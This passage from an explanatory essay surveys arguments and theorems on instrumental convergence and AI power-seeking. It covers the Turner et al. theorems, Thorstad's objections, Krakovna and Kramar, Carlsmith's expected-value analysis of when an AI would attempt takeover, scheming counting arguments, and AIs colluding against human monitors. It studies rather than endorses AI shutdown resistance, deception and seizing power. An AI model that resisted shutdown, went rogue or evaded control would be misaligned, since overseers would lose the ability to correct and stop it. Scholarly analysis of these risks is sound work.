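Clark replies that two of Gallow's biases, towards keeping desires and towards keeping choices open, are the ones that matter for whether an AI will accept human control. Clark adds that the case for avoiding shutdown follows from the agent's goal alone, without any assumption about random goals. If a goal takes a week of work, switching the agent off partway through makes success less likely. That is correct when nobody else would finish the work, but it leaves open how much the agent would risk to avoid shutdown.

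A weaker point in Gallow's model is the assumption that we can't infer how much Sia values one world from how much it values others. In the model, even if Sia loves a world in which it took over a steelworks and made a million paperclips, we can't infer whether it would love a world in which it made a million paperclips some other way. But a goal usually attaches to some feature of the world, such as the number of paperclips, so an agent will tend to favour any action that produces more of that feature. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues on safe objectives had a similar weakness, except that its assumption made the danger look greater rather than smaller. Gallow does have a reason for allowing such strange desires. If a superintelligence really could want anything, it might want to calculate digits of pi and also dislike taking time off to seize atoms it could use for the calculation.

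### Tarsney's definition of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that cares only about final outcomes, not how it reaches them. The agent moves through a decision tree in which some forks are its own choices and others are decided by chance. Each strategy gives it a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. His framework makes fewer assumptions about goals and environments than the theorems on power-seeking from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards.

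Tarsney's "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. The draw does not favour any outcome over another in advance or rule out any utility function, and it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not require the values of different outcomes to be independent. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is a weakly convergent goal if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to choose it.

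The result depends on what makes position A more powerful than position B:

| Sense of "more powerful" | What A offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that B offers, and others | Chooses A more often than B |
| Interiority | Every lottery that B offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | Chooses A almost certainly |
| Inclusion after swapping outcomes | The same as inclusion, once we relabel B's outcomes | Chooses A at least as often as B |
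| Interiority after swapping outcomes | The same as interiority, once we relabel B's outcomes | Chooses A more often than B |

As an example of inclusion, suppose A offers a choice of paperclips, staples or clocks, while B offers only paperclips or staples. If the agent has no ties in its preferences, there is a one in three chance that it likes clocks best and chooses A. Otherwise A and B are equally good and it picks one at random, so overall it chooses A two times out of three. For interiority, suppose B gives each of the three outcomes a one in three chance, while in A the agent can raise any one of them to 40 per cent. Every agent that cares which outcome it gets will choose A.

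Swapping outcomes makes it possible to compare positions that have nothing in common. A choice between paperclips and staples gives as much power as a choice between clocks and stamps, even though a particular agent might want only one of the four.

Tarsney thinks his results partly vindicate Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, whatever happens without it. An agent that survives can usually get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and has other options as well. Free information cannot take options away, because an agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power increase the chance of success at many different tasks, which brings them close to interiority. Tarsney acknowledges that these arguments involve some idealisation. For instance, the argument about survival does not fit an agent that cares whether it exists.

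Gallow had already raised an objection to definitions of this kind. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice, then of course it is useful, but so are birthday candles that require no sacrifice to obtain, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to stockpile those. Tarsney replies that his results also apply when gaining power requires some sacrifice. An agent that would certainly choose A over B will also accept some risk of a bad outcome to get A, if the risk is small enough.

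The larger problem is that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so neither resulting position offers every option the other does. Tarsney proves that no numerical power score covering every position can correctly predict, for all random agents, that they will usually choose the higher-scoring one.

His proof compares two positions. For example, with ten possible outcomes, an agent in the "veto" position can rule out one, which leaves the other nine equally likely. An agent in the "boost" position can raise one outcome's chance to 25 per cent, which leaves each of the others with a one in twelve chance. An agent that is easy to please hates one outcome and finds the other nine perfect. The veto guarantees it a perfect result, while the boost leaves a one in twelve chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that is hard to please wants one outcome and finds the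 rest worthless. The boost gives it a 25 per cent chance of success, while the veto gives it only about 11 per cent. Which position is more powerful, in any sense that predicts behaviour, depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't work that out without knowing something about how the agents get their goals.

This problem shrinks as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has both a veto and a boost, so it does not have to choose between them. No position can be better for an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis is therefore more informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining control of almost everything than about one in a world like ours. Here, even the most powerful people fall far short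 of such control, and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

Even then, the agent must weigh what it could lose. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and a failed attempt at absolute power leads to the worst. An agent that expects 0.05 without an attempt will try if its chance of success is above 5 per cent, whereas an agent that expects 0.99 will try only if its chance is above 99 per cent. Both would find absolute power useful, but if the chance of success were between those two figures, only the first would try to gain it. An AI whose goals are easy to satisfy within human institutions resembles the second agent, so the modest goals discussed earlier can make an attempt much less likely, even if they do not remove the incentive.

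Tarsney leaves open whether an agent might intrinsically dislike seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider such a dislike no more likely than an intrinsic liking, so agents might still tend to seek power on balance. But he does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and their values might predictably steer them away from power. He also notes that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

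### Is the thesis too vague to predict anything?

In the LessWrong essay *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction about the real world. Arepo, who writes as a non-expert, suspects that no definition can fix this. The essay finds the thesis a poor model of how AI systems behave, even on the most charitable reading. It also groups the thesis with other sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, which have very rarely succeeded, and complains that many people in AI safety still rely heavily on it when they predict an AI takeover.

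The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin makes a more technical version of the complaint in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024). He argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means raising the probability of success, for example, we need to know what to compare that probability with. Having money makes success more likely than having none, but spending a year earning it may make success less likely than starting work today. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well an action fits a goal, and argues that neither kind supports a dangerous form of convergence.

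The complaint is fair for many informal uses of the thesis. Almost anything an agent does increases its ability to do something, so people can describe any behaviour as power-seeking after the fact. But Tarsney's definitions are precise, and we can use them to predict which of two positions a random agent will favour, at least where one includes the other. So the thesis is coherent, although its precise form covers fewer situations than people often assume.

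It also allows predictions without a full ranking of options. Yudkowsky imagines finding a huge machine strung with superconducting cables. We could tell that technologically advanced aliens had made it without knowing what it was for, because such cables are useful for many purposes. Researchers can apply the same reasoning to AI systems by putting agents with unrelated goals in the same situation and checking whether they adopt the same means. They can then change the situation so that those means no longer help. If the agents were planning, the behaviour should stop. If it continues, as it did for the grid-world agent with its useless key, a habit or a learned association is a better explanation than instrumental reasoning.

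A test like this can show the direction of an incentive, but not how often an agent will act on it. Clark concedes to Gallow that direction without magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". To estimate how often an AI would seek power, we would need to know which goals its training tends to produce, what it expects to achieve without more power, and what it would lose if it tried and failed.

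## What the theorems on power-seeking prove

Gallow and Tarsney gave an agent random goals and asked what it would choose. The best-known theorems on power-seeking apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Critics accept the proofs but dispute how much we can learn from them about the AI systems that developers train.

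### States, actions, rewards and discounting

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent sees which of a finite number of states the world is in and picks an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the state is everything on the screen, and the actions are the directions the player can move.

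A reward function gives each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives whenever it is in that state. The discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts more than a third as much as a reward now.

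A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. It is optimal for a reward function if no other policy yields a larger total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

### A formula for power

In their model, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each reward function represents one possible goal, so they measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

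POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

In this formula, s is the state, R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. V*(s, γ) is the total reward, discounted by γ, that an optimal policy for R collects from s onwards. E[...] is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution that the modeller chooses. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, which stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

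Alexander Turner, the lead author, gives an example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal guide to the theorems. An agent chooses to eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend, then does that forever. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of n rewards is n/(n + 1) on average, so the agent's power is 3/4 with three options, 2/3 with two and 1/2 with one.

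Power in this sense depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose one roommate chooses today's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they will both live next year. The first has more power if the discount factor γ is close to 0, and the second if it is close to 1. Power-seeking is defined by comparing the actions available at each step, so an agent can seek power at one step and discard it at the next. Turner gives the example of a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money.

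### The two main theorems

How much power a state has depends on which reward functions go into the average. If shutdown were the only state that ever carried a reward, for example, it would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on any one distribution of reward functions by starting with an arbitrary reward function and considering every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. A result holds "for most reward functions" if it is true under at least as many rearrangements as the opposite result, whichever reward function we start with.

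The first theorem is that states with more options have more power. An option is a pattern of visits to states, including how soon and how often the agent visits each one. If we can swap the labels of some states so that every option available from state B becomes an option available from state A, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions, at every discount rate. To prove this, take any rearrangement of the rewards among states that gives B more power. Swapping the rewards of the relabelled states produces a different rearrangement that gives A more power, so the rearrangements that favour B can't outnumber those that favour A.

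The second theorem is that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose one action opens up a relabelled copy of everything another action does, and possibly more, and the agent can reach the two regions only through these actions. Then the first action is optimal at least as often as the second, again for most reward functions and at every discount rate.

Few environments are symmetrical enough for this theorem to apply exactly. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another version for agents that maximise only their average reward in the long run. It compares only the states, or cycles of states, in which an agent can end up. Modellers usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, and most environments offer many other places to end up, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can move into it and reach one "game over" screen, or move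 away and keep access to thousands of other endings. Most reward functions favour moving away, though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

### Counting 24 orders

A small example shows how the counting works. An agent can enter a shutdown state and stay there forever, or go to a junction and choose one of three other end states: a workshop, a library or a garden. The four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the junction has a reward of 0.

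There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of them, because the other three rewards can go to the other three states in 6 ways. In the other 18, the highest reward is in the workshop, the library or the garden, so a patient agent avoids shutdown. Over the 24 orders, shutdown has an average power of 2.5 and the junction has an average power of 3.75.

An impatient agent behaves differently, because going on means taking a step with no reward. It goes on only if γ times the best reward beyond the junction is greater than the reward for shutdown.

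| Discount rate γ | Orders that favour going on | Orders that favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 18 | 6 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.75 | 12 | 12 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | 6 | 18 |
| Below 0.25 | 0 | 24 |

If the agent could reach the three other end states as quickly as shutdown, the count would be 18 to 6 at every discount rate. This is why the second theorem requires one region to contain a true copy of the other, including the timing.

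The optimal action can also be the one that leads to less power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. This can happen because extra options raise an agent's average prospects even when many agents have no use for them.

Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state of the world and acts optimally, whereas in most real tasks the agent sees only part of it, and learned policies are rarely optimal. The theorems also give every rearrangement of a reward function the same weight, although designers usually try to specify a good one. Turner and colleagues reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function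 that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking control

One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that they support the wrong claim, namely that an AI would resist shutdown. In Thorstad's view, this claim normally serves to answer people who say we could switch off an AI that was trying to take over. It does not explain why the AI would try to take over in the first place.

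Turner and colleagues conjecture that when the discount factor γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But this extrapolates from the theorems, and they acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

Thorstad considers two ways to argue from the theorems to the disempowerment of humanity. The first is that an agent might seize resources to keep its options open, but he cites Gallow's point that a world without people might offer fewer options. The second is that the theorems might show that agents seek power itself. But "power" in the formula only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

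*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that the informal argument from self-preservation needs stronger premises to show that an AI would resist shutdown on a catastrophic scale.

In an older model of resource use, described in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divided the universe into regions and imagined an agent that maximises the sum of its utilities across them. The agent does not mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would produce more utility elsewhere. Thorstad replies that this result is about how the agent weighs one good against another and depends little on instrumental convergence. The model still shows how ordinary maximisation could lead to harm, in the same way that it left people with no upkeep in the earlier example.

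Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that an AI would try to take control. But resistance to shutdown would be a serious problem even in an AI that had no plan to take control, because its operators could no longer stop it if they found that its goal was wrong.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that designers could remove the threat by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave, and it does nothing there except harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of every other region, so the second theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

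A simplified version of this change replaces shutdown in the small example with ten harmless states, in any of which the agent can remain. There are now 13 end states, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so a patient agent chooses the harmless region in 10 out of 13 reward draws, or about 77 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for shutdown in the original example.

According to Thorstad, a defender of the theorems has two replies. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case we could deal with the danger by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. The other is that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them all about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second reply, but a defender who makes it has to give up the counting argument. If ten similar states deserve no more weight than one, the fact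 that shutdown is a single state is little evidence of how likely an agent is to choose it.

The second reply is more convincing. It does not affect Clark's argument that an agent with unfinished work has a reason to avoid shutdown, because that argument does not depend on counting states. Entering Dreamland would stop the work just as shutdown would. But the argument gives no reason to expect an agent to resist shutdown if it has finished its task or wants to do what its operators ask.

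### Which rewards does training produce?

Finally, Thorstad objects that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us little about what that agent will do. An agent that values shutdown above everything else will choose shutdown, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would make it avoid shutdown. The number of such rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

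Thorstad compares this with his own values. He gives helping an old lady across the street a value of 1 and robbing her a value of −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he does not think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour a crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit one. He expects the same of a superintelligent AI whose training and ability to learn values are reasonable, if imperfect.

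His 2024 paper describes a related problem, "designer neutrality". The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, so at most they show that designers need to use some judgement.

This is the most important of the three objections, because it applies to any argument that counts possible goals without asking how an AI acquires them. But the objection only removes a reason to expect bad goals. To expect good ones, we would need evidence that training shapes an AI's values about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's. Thorstad's 2024 paper distinguishes between understanding that something is wrong and being motivated to avoid it, and the evidence it cites from existing systems is about understanding.

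### Procedures that developers can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, moved the theory closer to real training by dropping the assumption that agents act optimally. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is "retargetable" from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if rearranging the setting can make it choose an outcome in B whenever it would have chosen one in A.

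Their main theorem shows that at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A if every setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two of these rearrangements produce the same new setting. In the small example, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for the workshop, the library or the garden. Each of the 6 orders that favour shutdown therefore gives 3 that favour going on, which accounts for all 18.

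A procedure can meet the condition without being intelligent. One that picks an end state at random meets it because, whatever the rewards are, it picks one of the three others more often than shutdown. A procedure that always takes the same action does not meet the condition, because changing the rewards doesn't change what it does.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theorem with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game about exploring a temple for treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, so rearranging the rewards cannot send it anywhere else. A better algorithm can also explore the next three rooms. If a key in the first room is worth more than a sword in another, the agent stays for the key, and if we swap the two rewards, it leaves to get the sword. From cases like this, they argue that better training methods will tend to be more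 retargetable. They speculate that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function.

The argument has some force because developers want methods that can train a system for many different tasks. However, the theorem does not answer Thorstad's objection, because it still counts settings equally and developers do not choose rewards at random.

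The result also depends on what the settings apply to. Suppose a player has five possible moves and will die unless it moves down. A procedure that scores final outcomes will usually move down, because there are many outcomes it can reach only by surviving. A procedure that scores the moves themselves will usually choose one of the other four and die. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice. Their distinction supports part of Amodei's point about AI models that learn how to act as well as what to aim for. To the extent that a system chooses actions for their own sake, these theorems give no reason to expect it to protect its options.

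### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training, and they consider every goal that would have made its behaviour in training optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

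Krakovna and Kramar then place the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. During training, the agent never visited any of the states it can reach from there, so the training data put no limits on the rewards for those states. We can swap those rewards among the states, and the resulting goal will fit the data just as well. If the agent is patient enough and there are n states that it can keep returning to, it avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit. That is 75 per cent for three such states and 99 per cent for ninety-nine.

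They list their simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training picks that goal at random from all the goals that fit the data.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent cares a great deal about the future.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it visited in training.

The assumption that the goal is chosen at random is the most doubtful of these. It means that the agent learns nothing from training about unfamiliar states. Marklund and colleagues similarly assumed that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about others. In this model, an agent that learned to stop when asked in a thousand familiar situations would be no more likely to stop in a new one.

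The result also depends partly on the assumption that no reward is negative. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect other rewards repeatedly. Under that assumption, carrying on can never lower the agent's total reward. If carrying on might bring repeated penalties, more goals would favour shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem shows that an agent is unlikely to prefer shutdown if it has a long-term goal and training has left its preferences about new situations largely undetermined. The theorem does not establish how often training does this, and Krakovna and Kramar call for research on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

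### Turner's later doubts

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his informal guide, calling the guide "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal. In modern reinforcement learning, Turner argues, reward is mainly a number the training algorithm uses to decide how strongly to adjust the network after each action. The trained network need not represent that number or try to increase it, so we may learn little about the network from knowing which policy would be optimal for a reward function.

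At that point Turner still thought that the work on retargetable decision-makers treated reward more realistically. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he called both papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking.

That essay mainly criticises a different counting argument, about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while it pursues its own. The argument is that more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than to be honest, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that uses the example of networks trained to add four-digit numbers. A function that fits the training examples can return anything for the other sums, so almost every function that fits is wrong about most of them. If counting functions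 were a good guide to the result of training, a trained network would nearly always fail on new sums, but in practice such networks learn to add numbers they have not seen.

This example also counts against the assumption, made in Krakovna and Kramar's model, that training picks at random among all the goals that fit the training data. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, though not necessarily the ones we want. Turner thinks a better counting argument would have to measure how many settings of a network's internal parameters lead to each kind of behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who defends a counting argument for scheming, has said that his version was about parameters, or another way of weighting possibilities, and never about functions. Turner replies that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to make that argument.

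Despite his reassessment, Turner still worries about people building AI agents and telling them to carry out large-scale projects, and he says explicitly that he is not arguing that alignment is easy. His criticism does not cover systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a reader asked about very long reinforcement learning on real outcomes, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency. This exception covers more systems now than in 2024, since leading developers train their models to work as agents on long tasks.

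The theorems could still describe an AI that plans towards a goal of its own, whether or not that goal matches its training reward. Clark uses them to argue that AI systems have a reason to avoid human control, but claims only that they hold for optimal policies and under the stated assumptions about training. Clark considers it an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

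## From wanting power to disempowering humanity

Even if power is useful for almost any goal, anyone arguing that an AI would disempower humanity still has to explain why it would think it worth trying to seize power. They also have to explain why it would take control from humanity when stealing a few servers might give it enough power.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad gives names to three claims that correspond to premises 3, 4 and 5 of the argument, each harder to establish than the one before:

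- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

To illustrate the gaps between these claims, Thorstad says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. The money would help with many of his goals, but he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He might compromise those values now and then, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large sum. Nearly everyone wants some money, far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people don't expect to succeed at ruling the world and also find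 the idea unappealing.

An AI may lack both the values and the limits that restrain people. A person has one body and needs other people's help for almost everything, while software can copy itself and work without rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, citing Carlsmith, think it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. If they are right, human restraint depends more on our limits than Thorstad's example suggests, and an AI without those limits could be dangerous even if its values were much like ours.

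A reader of Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* objected that this kind of argument "proves too much". He fully shares his values with almost no one, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. Another reader replied that this was really an objection to the premise that some AIs could take over very easily. But the rest of the world could easily overpower any one person, so the example has some force. It is limited because the rest of the world isn't a single agent with a single plan, and its members support laws that protect each of them.

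Defenders of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit often argue from misalignment, meaning that an AI's goals or behaviour differ from what people want. Thorstad answers that a slight misalignment would not be enough to make an AI dangerous. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous AI might treat human disempowerment as much less bad than it is, which he calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss, which he calls "rapid swamping". Suppose an AI scores disempowerment at minus one billion and each paperclip at plus one. It gives people a great deal of weight, but it will disempower them once it sees a way to make more than a billion extra paperclips.

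Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors this large. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. When Thorstad suggested this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what a system would do if it could carry out the plan, but it does count against the idea that an advanced AI would take an instruction literally because it couldn't understand what people meant.

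Sharadin argues that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. More power would keep helping an AI whose goal is to "maximize pleasure", whereas "have fun tonight" is limited in time and space. They add that an AI with a better way of reaching its goal could still seek power as well, just as people who know that water is vital also look after their health in other ways. They think disempowering humanity would be very useful to a sufficiently superior AI and have few drawbacks for it. Their reply is much weaker for an AI that would have to take serious risks to do so.

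### When seeking power makes sense to the agent

Carlsmith admits in *When Should We Worry About AI Power-Seeking?* (2025) that some of his earlier work was too vague about instrumental convergence. He uses "going rogue" to mean an AI seeking power in harmful ways that nobody intended, and describes three sets of prerequisites for the standard version of this behaviour.

The agency prerequisites concern planning. The AI must be able to make plans, choose between them and carry them out, and its planning must drive what it does. A language model might write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their effects on the world. The AI must also stick to its plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. Finally, it must consider plans that involve going rogue. It might never consider them because it would reject them anyway, just as many employees never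 think of embezzling money. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on an AI to overlook a plan it would have liked.

The motivation prerequisites are that some part of the AI's motivation concerns results in the world, and that the AI looks far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if they would be useful. An AI could meet these prerequisites without being a pure consequentialist or having a single goal, because only part of its motivation has to concern results in the world.

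The incentive prerequisites are met when the AI's options and motives together make going rogue the better choice from its own point of view. Carlsmith compares how satisfied the AI is with its best alternative to going rogue, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to gain that power, and how much it dislikes trying and failing.

He gives the example of an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system. She could get about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and spend her life on the run, and she thinks she has only an even chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money, objects to lying and stealing, and fears being caught.

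Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, by default. Companies want AIs that can run long projects without help, and he thinks existing agents meet many of these conditions, at least weakly. He is much less sure that the incentive prerequisites will hold, even for superintelligent agents.

### How likely must success be?

The trade-off is easiest to see in an agent that calculates exact expected values, though Carlsmith does not assume that an AI does this. Let C be the value to the agent of continuing to cooperate, S the value of a successful takeover, and F the value of a failed one. Let K be the value the agent subtracts for making the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If the chance of success is p, the attempt has an expected value of p × S + (1 − p) × F − K. The agent prefers the attempt when this exceeds C, which requires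 p to be greater than (C + K − F) / (S − F).

Suppose an agent values cooperation at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it has no objection to the attempt itself, trying to take over is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. If it values cooperation at 95 instead, the chance must be above 95 per cent. If it values cooperation at 60 but objects to taking over enough to subtract 20 from both outcomes of an attempt, the chance must be above 80 per cent.

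| Case | Cooperation (C) | Success (S) | Failure (F) | Cost of attempt (K) | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| More satisfied | 95 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Has scruples | 60 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| More satisfied and has scruples | 95 | 100 | 0 | 20 | No chance is high enough |
| Failure is very bad | 60 | 100 | −100 | 0 | 80% |
| Failure is mild | 60 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 20% |
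| Expects replacement | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The last two rows show how an agent can become much more willing to gamble without becoming more ambitious. The agent has little to lose if a failed attempt leads only to somewhat less interesting work. If it expects its operators to replace it with a system that has different goals, cooperation may be worth almost nothing to it, and it will accept very poor odds.

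People can influence these numbers. Better security lowers the chance of success, and an AI that gets more of what it wants from cooperating has less reason to stop. Threats could make failure worse for the AI, but Carlsmith urges great caution with them, for both ethical and practical reasons. He distinguishes between "option control", which changes what an AI can do, and "motivation control", which changes what it wants. Societies use both against crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks AI safety researchers have focused too much on the extremes of an AI that can be trusted with almost any amount of power and an AI that is unable to do harm, whatever its goals.

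### What changes when takeover is easy

Much of the older literature assumes that a superintelligence would have what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", one large enough for complete world domination. If the AI could also take over very easily and in many ways, most of the safeguards in the table would matter much less.

Suppose the chance of success is 99 per cent. If failure is worth 0, an attempt has an expected value of 99 for an agent without scruples. Lowering the value of failure to −100 reduces this only to 98, because failure is so unlikely. The chance of success is also now higher than the 95 per cent needed by the agent that values cooperation at 95.

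Scruples about the method can also fail to deter an agent that has many routes to takeover, because it can choose the one it dislikes least. Suppose its scruples subtract 20 from the value of a takeover that involves lying, but only 2 from one that involves nothing it counts as a lie. The second attempt is then worth 97, so even the more satisfied agent prefers it. Carlsmith thinks this problem may be manageable if developers have good control over an AI's scruples. They could rule out lying, manipulation, hacking and anything else that people would object to at the time, which might leave few routes.

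An agent's values can protect people even when a takeover is certain to succeed, provided those values apply to the result as well as the method. If the agent dislikes ruling people without their consent, a successful takeover is worth less to it whatever method it uses. An agent that values cooperation at 95 and a successful takeover at 90 has no reason to attempt one, however easy it would be. A rule against taking over by any method would have the same effect, as long as the agent followed it. Locks, monitoring and penalties work mainly by making success less likely or failure worse, so they become less effective as an AI becomes far more capable than the people and machines guarding it.

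Carlsmith considers it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and some would have worked extensively on security and monitoring. Rival developers would also have powerful systems.

Relying on some AIs to control others creates another danger, because the AIs might cooperate against people. To do so, they would all have to be misaligned, willing to work together and able to avoid being caught. If their goals differed, each would also have to settle for a share of the gains. If sharing reduced the value of success from 100 to 70, the agent in the starting case would need a better than 86 per cent chance of success. Copies of the same model are more likely to have the same goals, but each copy could still want power for itself.

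Carlsmith expects the default path to superintelligence to lead to what he calls "global vulnerability", in which humanity keeps control only if its efforts to restrict AIs succeed or the AIs choose not to seize power. He leaves open how hard it would be to avoid disempowerment once that happens.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that an AI takeover would be much harder than many AI safety researchers assume. An AI would have to seize existing weapons, build its own, or persuade armed forces not to fight. Steckler once commanded a military company with about $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He writes that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. He also doubts that armed forces will soon hand control to AI, since some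 US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

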